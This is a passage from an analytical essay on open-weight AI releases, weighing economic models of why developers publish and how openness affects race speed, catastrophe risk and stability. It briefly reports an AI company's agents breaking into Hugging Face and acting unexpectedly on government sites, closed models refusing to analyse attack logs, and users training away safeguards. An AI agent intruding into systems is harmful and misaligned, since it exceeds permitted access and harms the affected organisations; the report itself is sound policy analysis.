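OpenAI was behind Anthropic on public benchmarks when it paused, and it had no promise that Anthropic or Google would pause too. This counts against the idea that a developer that is behind will always keep going. But eleven days is a short delay, about an eighth of the best open-weight models' lag in early December. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how a company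 reacts to an embarrassing incident than of how much risk of catastrophe it would accept to win.

The leaders' conduct is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while it was ahead, as one would expect if leaders are more careful. But Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States was leading China by a lot, meant to stay there, and so wouldn't be "putting on brakes."

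Moonshot, which was behind, weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability as a precaution, but it then published weights that it can't recall. These developers differ in their products, governments and beliefs about AI as well as their position in the race, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of falling behind. A better test would compare how much safety testing the same developer did when ahead and when behind, but companies rarely publish enough detail for that.

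## Why would a competitor give its model away?

A developer gives its model away when it expects to gain more than it loses in sales and secrets. This is most likely when the developer is behind its competitors, because few customers would have paid for its model anyway, or when it makes its money from something else. Leading developers publish models too, but they keep their best ones closed.

### What a developer can gain

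Moonshot opened its models to win users. Its first model, Kimi 1, was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap. By July 2026, American companies were building on them. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for a model of its own. Open weights also let other firms serve customers Moonshot can't, because it has too few chips or because those customers won't send confidential data to a Chinese company.

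Publishing a model can also weaken a rival's product. If a cheap model is good enough for most work, closed labs have to cut their prices or lose customers. The publisher loses little revenue if it wasn't selling much access to models itself. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as part of an attack on the AI giants' prices. Those prices leave plenty of room for undercutting. When Kimi K3 launched, it cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable and $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

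Amazon also sells computing. Anyone can download Ergo, but many companies would rather rent the machines to run it, and Amazon offers it through Bedrock, its service for running models. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second there, and 2,200 in a preview mode on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, it was unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first. Cloud sales may not be the whole explanation, since Herrera (2026) reports in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that the company wants to be more than an infrastructure provider. Amazon says that customers asked for the control that open weights give them.

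The chipmaker Nvidia benefits from open models even when other companies build them. If a few closed labs bought most of the world's AI chips, they could afford to design their own, which would cut into Nvidia's profits. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that this gives Nvidia a financial interest in a wider market.

A company may release its model because some researchers prefer to work where others can see and use what they make. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. He also said that a closed model would protect a company only for a while.

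A popular open model can also become a standard. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the hosting site Hugging Face. Developers who have built their tools around Qwen will find the next version easier to adopt than a competitor's model, and Alibaba can sell them the computing power to run Qwen.

National policy and conviction are harder to separate from business motives. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world and asked Washington to remove the hurdles they face. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg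 may well believe what he wrote, but two months later Meta chose not to give away Muse Wonder.

### Publishing as a move in the race

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each player, a company or a country, chooses whether to open its model. Player i's progress is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is 1 if player i opens its model and 0 if it doesn't, and dᵢ is the progress it makes by itself. δᵢ is what it gains from opening, for example through outsiders' bug fixes or a reputation that helps it recruit. Δⱼᵢ is what it gains if another player, j, opens, and the sum runs over all the other players. Each player wants the largest possible margin over its best rival:

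uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μ among the other players)

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Here, this means that a player opens its model if its own gain is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's progress. (The best rival may change, because opening a model can lift one competitor past another.)

Suppose three developers would each gain 3 points from opening their models. The first developer's model would be worth 6 points to the second, and the second's would be worth 4 to the first. The third's model is much weaker and would be worth 1 point to the first and 4 to the second.

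| Developer | Progress if all are closed | Own gain from opening | Rise in best rival's progress | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 3 | 6 | closed |
| Second | 95 | 3 | 4 | closed |
| Third | 80 | 3 | 1 | open |

When the third developer opens its model, the scores become 101, 99 and 83, and no developer wants to change its choice. The third developer is 18 points behind the first instead of 20. The first developer's lead over the second has shrunk from 5 points to 2, although neither of them published anything.

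Mladenovic and colleagues reach the same general conclusion that a weak player has the most reason to open if everyone else is closed, because the leaders learn little from its model. They also prove that an equilibrium, meaning a stable set of choices, always exists if players can open partially, such as by publishing only the weights. If players can only open fully or not at all, it is NP-hard to determine whether there is an equilibrium in which anyone opens, so no known method is fast when there are many players. But for the nine large developers in this race, a computer could check all 512 combinations of open and closed.

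The paper's result about what is best for society looks wrong. It gives conditions under which an equilibrium maximises total scientific progress, and these allow some developers to stay closed. But if all the gains are positive, each opened model adds to the total, so the total is highest when everyone opens. In the example, the first developer stays closed even though opening would add 3 points to its own progress and 6 to the second's.

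The paper also describes the race as winner-takes-all, but the payoffs in its model of the race are less extreme. The third developer publishes to cut its deficit from 20 points to 18, which would be worth nothing if only first place counted. The model leaves out money, and nobody has measured the gains in it. It explains well why a follower has little to lose by publishing, but it can't show how much a real company would gain.

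### Selling access or getting help

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) presents an economic model of a technology firm that owns an AI model and some of the products that can use it. If the firm opens the AI model, it gives up the income it could earn by selling access to other firms, but other firms' work improves the AI model and so raises the profits from the owner's products.

The model's quality in the next period is

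closed: q + ψK_A
open: q + ψK_A + φK_−A

where q is its present quality, K_A is the computing power the firm spends on using it, and K_−A is what everybody else spends. ψ and φ measure how much this use improves the model.

The firm opens its model only if its lead over the best existing open model is below some threshold. Above that threshold, other firms would pay so much for access that help from outsiders isn't worth the lost income. Medium-sized firms are the most likely to open their models. A small firm has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access, while a very large firm does most of the improving itself and needs little help.

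A firm's attitude to other people's open models also depends on its lead. It gains from a productive open community when its lead is small, but would rather have a weak one when its lead is large, which gives it a reason to lobby for restrictions. It also has a reason to keep its prices down, because customers who switch to the open model help to improve it.

Habibi compared this with data on major model releases. A developer whose model scored 10 points above the best open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. These are correlations from before DeepSeek-R1, when Chinese companies mattered much less.

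### Openness that helps the next competitor

A developer that publishes its model may also be helping a competitor that doesn't exist yet. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that sells access to its model and chooses how open to make it. Greater openness makes it cheaper for a customer to adapt the model for its own product, so the customer uses the model more.

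In a second period, a new developer offers an alternative. The customer can reuse what the first developer published when it adapts the new model, so openness makes switching easier. Its experience with the old model is useful only if it stays. It stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η₁ is how open the model was.

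In one numerical example, the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness, η₁, can be anything from 0 to 1.5. Use in the first period is Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(5 − fee)/2. If k is 0.2 and the developer charges 2.5, Q₁ is 1.25(1 + η₁), and the customer stays only if 0.25(1 + η₁) is at least η₁. Openness can therefore be at most one third.

At that level, the developer earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second, when competition forces the fee down to 0.5, for a total of 7.92. If it opened fully, it would earn 7.81 in the first period and then lose the customer, so restricting openness is slightly better. The table gives the best policy for three values of k.

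| Learning (k) | Fee at first | Openness | Total profit | Customer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 | leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.92 | stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.00 | stays |

If customers learn little from using the model, the developer can't keep them cheaply, so it makes the model fully open and charges as much as it can before they leave. If they learn more, it restricts openness to keep them. If they learn more still, it cuts the fee, and customers gain so much experience that they stay even though the model is fairly open.

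Forcing the developer to open its model fully can backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises the fee to 2.5, and use in the first period falls from 5.1 to 3.1. Society as a whole doesn't necessarily lose, because the customer can adapt the new model more cheaply later. With these numbers, society loses only if k is above about 0.257.

Xu and colleagues assume that the competing AI models are about equally capable, so their analysis fits a contest for customers better than a race to advanced AI. It still shows how a small change in the market could reverse a company's policy. At k = 0.2, full openness costs the developer only about 1% of its profit.

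### Do followers publish and leaders close?

OpenAI published gpt-oss in the same month as the closed GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so it gave away a useful model and kept its lead. This only partly fits the usual claim that developers publish their models when they are behind and stop when they lead. Anthropic fits the claim better, since it leads and publishes no weights.

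Meta did much the same a year later. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, but placed Muse Wonder close to the best closed models. Meta was also slow. In August it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but it released the weights more than nine weeks later. Meta may have spent part of the delay on extra safety training for the open version.

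Chinese developers hold things back too. Alibaba has offered its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Moonshot waits a week or two before it publishes weights, and during that time it is the only seller.

Being behind isn't enough to make a company publish its models. Moonshot kept Kimi 1 closed, even though it was further behind then than it is today. Amazon sold closed Nova models for two years before it released Ergo. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a matter of degree, which fits these companies better than a choice between open and closed.

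Habibi's rule, which is based on a model's lead over the best open alternative, explains Meta's and OpenAI's decisions better than their rank does. But Moonshot contradicted the rule when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better than every other downloadable model. Moonshot also has few products of its own, so it should have preferred to sell access. The rule probably fails because it assumes that customers already know how good each model is, but an unknown company that keeps its model closed may have no sales to lose.

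Muse Wonder will be a useful test of Habibi's rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro has ranked above it on the Intelligence Index since late October, so by that rule Meta has lost much of its reason to keep Muse Wonder closed.

### Can publishing pay for frontier training?

Publishing models hasn't yet paid for frontier training, and other income or investors have covered most of the cost. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was more than $200 million in May 2026, according to its financial adviser. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, Anthropic has added roughly 300 times that much annual revenue since May 2025. Moonshot's revenue has probably grown since it launched Kimi K3, but it would have to grow enormously to close that gap.

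Investors gave Moonshot $2 billion that same month, about ten times its annual revenue, at a valuation of over $20 billion. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses of their own. Meta can pay for open models out of its advertising income. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites reported AI capital spending by Meta of $60 billion to $65 billion, about 30 times what Moonshot raised.

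Moonshot is trying to earn more from its open models through their licences. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K2 licence required large companies to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue also needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell the model as a service. That covers almost every cloud company, and Moonshot will probably ask for a share of the revenue. Companies can still run K3 internally for free.

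If other firms sold 100 billion output tokens a day from Kimi K3 at $15 per million, they would take in about $550 million a year, and a 20% share of that revenue would give Moonshot $110 million. That would be a big help to a company with $200 million in revenue, but small next to what frontier labs earn. A higher revenue share would push up the price and drive customers to GLM or DeepSeek.

A company can benefit from publishing its models even if doing so can't fund frontier training. Publishing can attract investors, cloud customers or researchers, and staying close behind the frontier costs much less than leading.

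### What would make open developers stop?

Success might lead Moonshot to stop giving its models away. Once a developer is well known, it gains less attention from each release, and once its model is better than the alternatives, customers will pay for access. Moonshot will also probably go public soon, and its shareholders may ask why it lets other firms sell its main product. The delayed weights and the new licence are small steps towards closing its models.

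The American government could also make openness less attractive. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban the use of Chinese weights that anyone can download, because a download may count as information. Moonshot's new licence makes a ban easier, because if an American cloud company needs a contract with Moonshot, the government can block it. Interconnected points out that Moonshot's attempt to earn more therefore exposes the company to more regulation.

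Companies that publish models to support another business will stop if that business no longer benefits. Amazon has less reason to publish if customers run Ergo on other companies' machines. Nvidia's support depends partly on who leads the company, and Lambert called chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation in November a major setback for American open models. A serious accident or attack involving an open model could also change a company's mind about publishing, or its government's.

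Foster nevertheless expects openness to last and perhaps grow, because competition between AI firms drives it. Some developer will always be behind and want attention, so if one company stops publishing its models, another has a reason to take its place. The replacement may be much weaker, though. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, open models could have been nearly six months behind on December 3, as Ergo was, instead of three.

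## Does open release speed up progress?

Open release speeds up followers and may speed up leaders a little. Its effect on when advanced AI arrives is much less certain, because that date depends on whoever gets there first. Suppose the leader is 36 months from advanced AI and a follower is 40 months away. If open release cuts the follower's lag from four months to two, advanced AI still arrives in 36 months, unless the follower overtakes the leader or causes it to move faster.

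### Sharing ideas and tightening the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the short-run effects of openness from the long-run effects. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code and research findings as soon as possible, which is more than most open developers do today.

In the short run, openness lets more people use techniques that already exist. Over a longer period, it also changes how much research people do. Developers waste less effort repeating each other's work, but a company earns less from finding an idea that rivals can copy for free, so it may spend less on research.

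Bostrom thinks the result depends on whether one developer opens up or everybody has to. A developer that publishes by choice probably speeds up progress, since its rivals can still profit from their own secrets. A law or social norm that pushed all developers to publish could speed progress up or slow it down. Companies would keep some reasons to do research, because copying takes rivals time and the best researchers like to publish. (Even a voluntary release might backfire. Bostrom cites an economic model in which free inventions can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.)

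Bostrom expects slightly more openness to have at most a "modest" effect on the speed of AI development in the long run. He worries more that it would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build something close to the best AI.

A leader in a close race may be unable to pause without losing its lead. Suppose it needs six months to make a nearly finished AI safe. It can do this work and still come first if it is a year ahead, but if it is only three months ahead, it gives up first place to a rival that may be less careful. The leader can also lose its position by adopting a safety measure that makes the AI much slower.

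Bostrom also gives a reason why openness might make the race less intense. Developers that expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

### What followers gain

The best evidence of how an open release affects other people's research comes from LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to researchers on February 24, 2023. Habibi counted the weekly activity of two groups on GitHub, a site where programmers share code: people who had contributed code to papers about language models, and contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI. After the release, the language-model group became significantly more active relative to the other group.

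If researchers had only replaced an older open model with LLaMA, the field would have gained a one-time improvement. More research activity could also make the technology improve faster.

The timing makes the result hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, and interest in language models was already rising quickly, so a comparison with programmers outside AI can't show how much of the extra activity would have happened without LLaMA. Habibi acknowledges this problem and had no direct data on who used the model, though the result held up under several methods. GitHub activity is also a better measure of effort than of progress.

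There are more direct signs that followers made progress with LLaMA. Other developers trained it further to make MathCoder and WizardCoder, which approached or slightly exceeded GPT-4's scores on a mathematics test and a programming test, though LLaMA itself was far behind on both. Later open developers also reused each other's designs, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's V3.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that how much an open release helps developers who are behind depends on whether it includes data, code and documentation as well as weights.

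Published material is also less useful if it doesn't fit the next developer's model. In their model of competition, Xu and colleagues divide a customer's cost of adapting a newcomer's model by 1 + γη₁, where η₁ is how open the first developer was and γ is how well its published material carries over. When η₁ is 1, the cost halves if γ is 1 but falls by only a third if γ is 0.5.

### Pressure on leaders

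Open releases can change a leading lab's release schedule. A week after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* (2025). But releasing models sooner doesn't necessarily speed up research. If OpenAI had already finished those models, customers got them sooner, but work on the next one went no faster.

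Leaders can also use what others publish. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier labs should have to release small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives to develop safety and interpretability tools. It says that several of these tools were later applied to closed frontier models. The leaders plausibly did benefit from an open model in this way, but the claim comes from advocates of a release requirement, and the number of studies doesn't show how much time the leaders saved.

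A leader that stops improving soon loses its customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share.

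Most of this pressure seems to come from other closed labs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical leading developer that stopped improving would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If every closed developer stopped at once, each would still lose about 41% to open models. The second figure is rough because the group used to represent open models consists mostly of community-modified versions and small models without benchmark scores. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch.

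The same competition could slow leaders down by taking revenue they need for research. So far, market growth has offset much of the loss. Among frontier models still on sale a year after launch, the median model's revenue was only 8% lower, because total paid revenue on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. The largest labs' total revenue grew much more slowly. If the market had grown only at their rate, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

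Open models also reduce how much developers gain from improving AI, relative to how much customers gain. By one calculation in the same paper, a developer gains 74 cents by taking business from rivals for every dollar of benefit that customers get without paying for it. If the best open-weight model got closer to the frontier, the developer's gain would fall to 51 cents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in better models, but their calculation doesn't include the risk of a catastrophe.

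The leading labs show little sign of slowing, since their revenue growth and Anthropic's progress have both sped up. Nobody knows how fast the labs would have moved without open competitors, so this evidence rules out only a very large slowdown caused by those competitors.

### What bond markets seemed to expect

Investors may believe that open and closed models will affect the economy differently. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die before then, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates.

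In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren (2026) studied US government bond yields around the releases of 23 open-weight and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025. He measured how yields moved, relative to their overall trend, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference between the two is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the rise around open releases is only borderline significant on its own (p = 0.04 to 0.08). Björkegren found no clear effect when he pooled all the releases. Yields on one-year bonds hardly moved after either kind of release.

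Björkegren also checked whether something other than openness explained the pattern. Neither a model's test score nor its distance from the frontier explained it. Among the open models, having a Chinese developer made no clear difference.

The change in yields could mean that investors expect open models to speed up economic growth, or that they think open models make human extinction more likely, since either belief would move yields in the same direction. Björkegren also suggests that companies might borrow more to adapt and run open models themselves, which could raise interest rates without making AI research any faster. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release, which is evidence that bond investors were not responding to a change in the expected date.

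The study's sample is also small for its question. Its 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, roughly twice as many as the period contained, so the average day fell in about two windows. Björkegren's method accounts for this overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. It can't fully remove the effects of other news that came out at the same time. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai.

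### Why full publication could slow a race

In the model from Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), complete openness would make labs go much slower. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In a model with N labs, each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. A larger share gets the lab to advanced AI sooner but leaves less time for safety research to build up. A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI ruins all the labs.

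Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is how much H falls if every lab takes one more month. For example, if V is 1%, H falls by 0.01.

Suppose N labs are equally far along and one considers finishing a month sooner. Its AI accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so finishing sooner adds V/N to the hazard. In return, the lab gets its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.

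It also gets a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. A level lab wins with probability 1/N, and a month's head start raises this by about κ(N − 1)/N². Let Π be the value of the prize and B what each lab has anyway if there is no catastrophe. A lab's expected payoff is then Π/N + B, and the better odds raise it by a proportion of

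κ(N − 1)π / N, where π = Π / (Π + NB)

So π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A racing lab stops speeding up when the extra hazard equals the two benefits:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must have before a racing lab will accept the delay:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all of them finish together. Nobody's odds change, and the labs jointly count the whole hazard. They compare V with r alone, so the coordinated hurdle is

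V = r

Gan's example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the coordinated hurdle.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
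| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Delay helps so much because safety research continues at 5% of compute, and each year of that research cuts the later hazard by about 64%. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months even a research share of 0.06% is more than three times the compute that a racing lab uses for research at the start.

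Now suppose every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. Research that brings the shared frontier forward by a month does so for every lab, so it adds the full V to the industry's hazard instead of V/N. Each lab therefore compares V with r, as it would under the common rule. If the solution is within the allowed range of research shares, the labs slow to the coordinated pace without anyone ordering them to.

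Gan represents the labs' pooled research by their average research share, so pooling doesn't make research more productive. This assumption hardly affects the conclusion in the fully open case, because if pooling did raise productivity, each lab would do less research until V reached r again.

Sharing findings would speed up the race a great deal if labs don't cut back on research. Suppose three labs pool findings that don't overlap, and each keeps spending half its compute on research. Gan's formula then gives a finishing date of about 12.5 months instead of 18. The labs would finish sooner because they duplicate less work, as in Bostrom's argument.

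### Releases as they are

Most developers that publish today are followers, and they share less than Gan's result requires. The frontier labs keep most of their findings private, so they can still get ahead and still face the racing hurdle. One lab slowing down alone doesn't change this much. In Gan's calculations, if one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

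Open developers also publish late, and any delay restores some of the reward for speed. With Gan's numbers, a lab three months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 39% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Open-source developers often publish weights without the full method, and any research that stays private gives its owner a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model of the race does not account for. If American labs shared everything and a Chinese lab shared nothing, the Chinese lab could still get ahead.

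Partial openness could speed up or slow down the race. If it lets more developers compete at the frontier, the race speeds up in Gan's model. The takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two racing labs, 18 with three and 15 with four, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75%, then 81%. These figures assume that extra labs don't add hazard at a given research share. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may do less research, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

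Open models could also slow the race by making first place less valuable. If they took enough business from the winner to cut π from 0.5 to 0.25, racing labs would spend only 8.4% of their compute on research. The takeoff period would last about 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured either effect, so the model can't show which one is larger.

Gan's inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and chooses κ to produce that result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8% and stretches the takeoff period to about 48 months. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs spend half their compute on research.

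AI researchers surveyed put the risk at a median of 5% to 10%, though a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than an average future. The slowdown also depends on delay making AI safer, because if the labs learned nothing from safety research over time, they would gain nothing by slowing down, whether they raced, followed a common rule or published everything.

### Where Bostrom and Gan disagree

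Bostrom and Gan disagree less about speed than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom expects a small increase in openness to speed up progress modestly at most, while Gan expects a large slowdown only if every lab publishes everything. Bostrom leaves open whether an openness rule that binds all developers would speed up or slow down progress. They also agree that developers have less reason to race if the benefits don't depend on winning. Both would expect a more dangerous race if partial openness creates more frontier competitors.

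Bostrom and Gan disagree about whether developers in a fully open race could slow down near the end. Bostrom thinks a developer that pauses to work on safety will lose its lead to another. In Gan's model, no lab has a lead to lose, and every lab wants to go slowly.

Gan gets this result by assuming that the labs are alike and have the same stake in avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom expects a large enough group of competitors to include one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. That developer might believe the danger is small or care more about reaching advanced AI early, and publishing its findings wouldn't change its mind.

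The conflict also depends on whether developers keep publishing until they reach advanced AI, since the last finding before then could be the most valuable one to keep secret. Bostrom notes that a developer can start open and close later, but that a policy it can reverse isn't a credible promise to share. OpenAI started open and became more closed after GPT-2.

On this point, Bostrom's assumptions are closer to how companies behave. Gan's result would need a rule that kept every lab, including foreign ones, publishing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and calls for safety controls and audits, so it isn't such a rule. It also leaves each lab free to go as fast as it likes.

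## Does open release make the race less stable?

Open release probably makes the race somewhat less stable, because it limits how long defenders have to prepare for a new capability and how long the leaders could pause. But it also makes it harder for a few companies to control advanced AI, and one more release adds little danger if attackers could get something just as good elsewhere.

In a stable race, developers who see danger can slow down without losing their position, and everyone else has time to adapt to each new capability.

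### The case against publishing weights

If a closed lab discovers that its model is better at helping criminals than it thought, it can retrain the model, ban accounts or switch it off. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could only fix the next version. Testing before release reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people often find ways to get more out of a model months later.

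Skilled users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards. The safeguards still deter people who lack the skill or patience to do so, and these people probably far outnumber the skilled users.

The lag of four to seven months in hacking limits how long defenders have to prepare, and fixing software takes up much of that time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry average of about 63 days for a published fix to reach everyone who needs it. With a four-month lag, that leaves about two months to find the flaw, write the fix and test it.

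### The case for publishing them

The developer of a closed model, or the developer's government, can decide who uses it. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Nobody can do that to a model that people have already downloaded. This makes a dangerous model harder to contain, but it also limits the power of dangerous people who would otherwise control access to it.

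Open weights only partly prevent concentration of power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3, so most people will still have to rent access to it. If one lab automated its research and pulled far ahead, open models from a few months earlier might do little to check its power.

Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the team first tried closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then did the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. This is only one case, and nobody measured how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Closed labs could also solve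 the problem without releasing weights, for example by giving identified emergency responders a mode with fewer refusals.

The last argument for publishing is that a new release may change very little. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people could have done anyway. Suppose Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anyone could still have downloaded Amazon's Ergo four weeks later, and Ergo scored only 14 points lower on the Progress Index. The marginal risk of Moonshot's release comes from those four weeks and 14 points rather than from everything the model can do. (On some tasks, of course, 14 points could matter a lot.)

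The problem with this argument is that every open developer can make it by pointing to the others. Each release might then add little risk on its own, even though together they add a lot.

### Who has to wait when a lab withholds a model?

Daniel Commey models withholding as a delay and examines whom it affects. Capable adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distill a closed model or use a foreign one. Many defenders are small organisations or volunteers who maintain software, and they often have fewer options. A third group, opportunists, will misuse whatever is easy to get.

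Capable adversaries find an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ_S a year, and defenders at λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Access in the future counts for less than access today, at a discount rate of ρ. The expected discounted time for which a group has access is then

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With immediate release, it would be 1/ρ. A rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

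In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries gain access at a rate of λ_S = 0.95 per year and defenders at λ_D = 0.70, with a discount rate of ρ = 0.35. Without release, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and get 2.09 discounted years of access, while defenders wait 1.43 years and get 1.90. Release would give both groups 2.86 discounted years, a gain of 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

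This helps the case for release only if the model is about as useful to defenders as to adversaries. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ_S = 2 and λ_D = 0.5). The chance that a group still has no substitute after a year is e^(−λ), which is 13.5% for adversaries and 60.7% for defenders. If the model is worth 1 to each group, release raises adversaries' expected value at one year by 0.135 and defenders' by 0.607. But if it is worth 5 to adversaries and 1 to defenders, adversaries gain 5 × 0.135 = 0.68, which is more than defenders gain.

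Opportunists are a bigger problem for supporters of open release. Opportunists have almost no way to get a substitute for a closed model, so they gain nearly all of its capabilities if it is released.

In the current race, the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, which becomes available to everyone on the same day. If a good enough one arrives after three months on average, that adds 4 to both of Commey's rates. Adversaries then wait 2.4 months and defenders 2.6, and the gap between them falls from four and a half months to about four days. Under these conditions, a single lab that withholds its model delays everyone, including the opportunists, by a few months but hardly affects which group gets access first.

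### Which release policy comes out best?

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, including a one-time penalty for weights that can't be taken back once released. The table shows how each policy scored with the illustrative values, and how often it scored best across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Score | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% of combinations |
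| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

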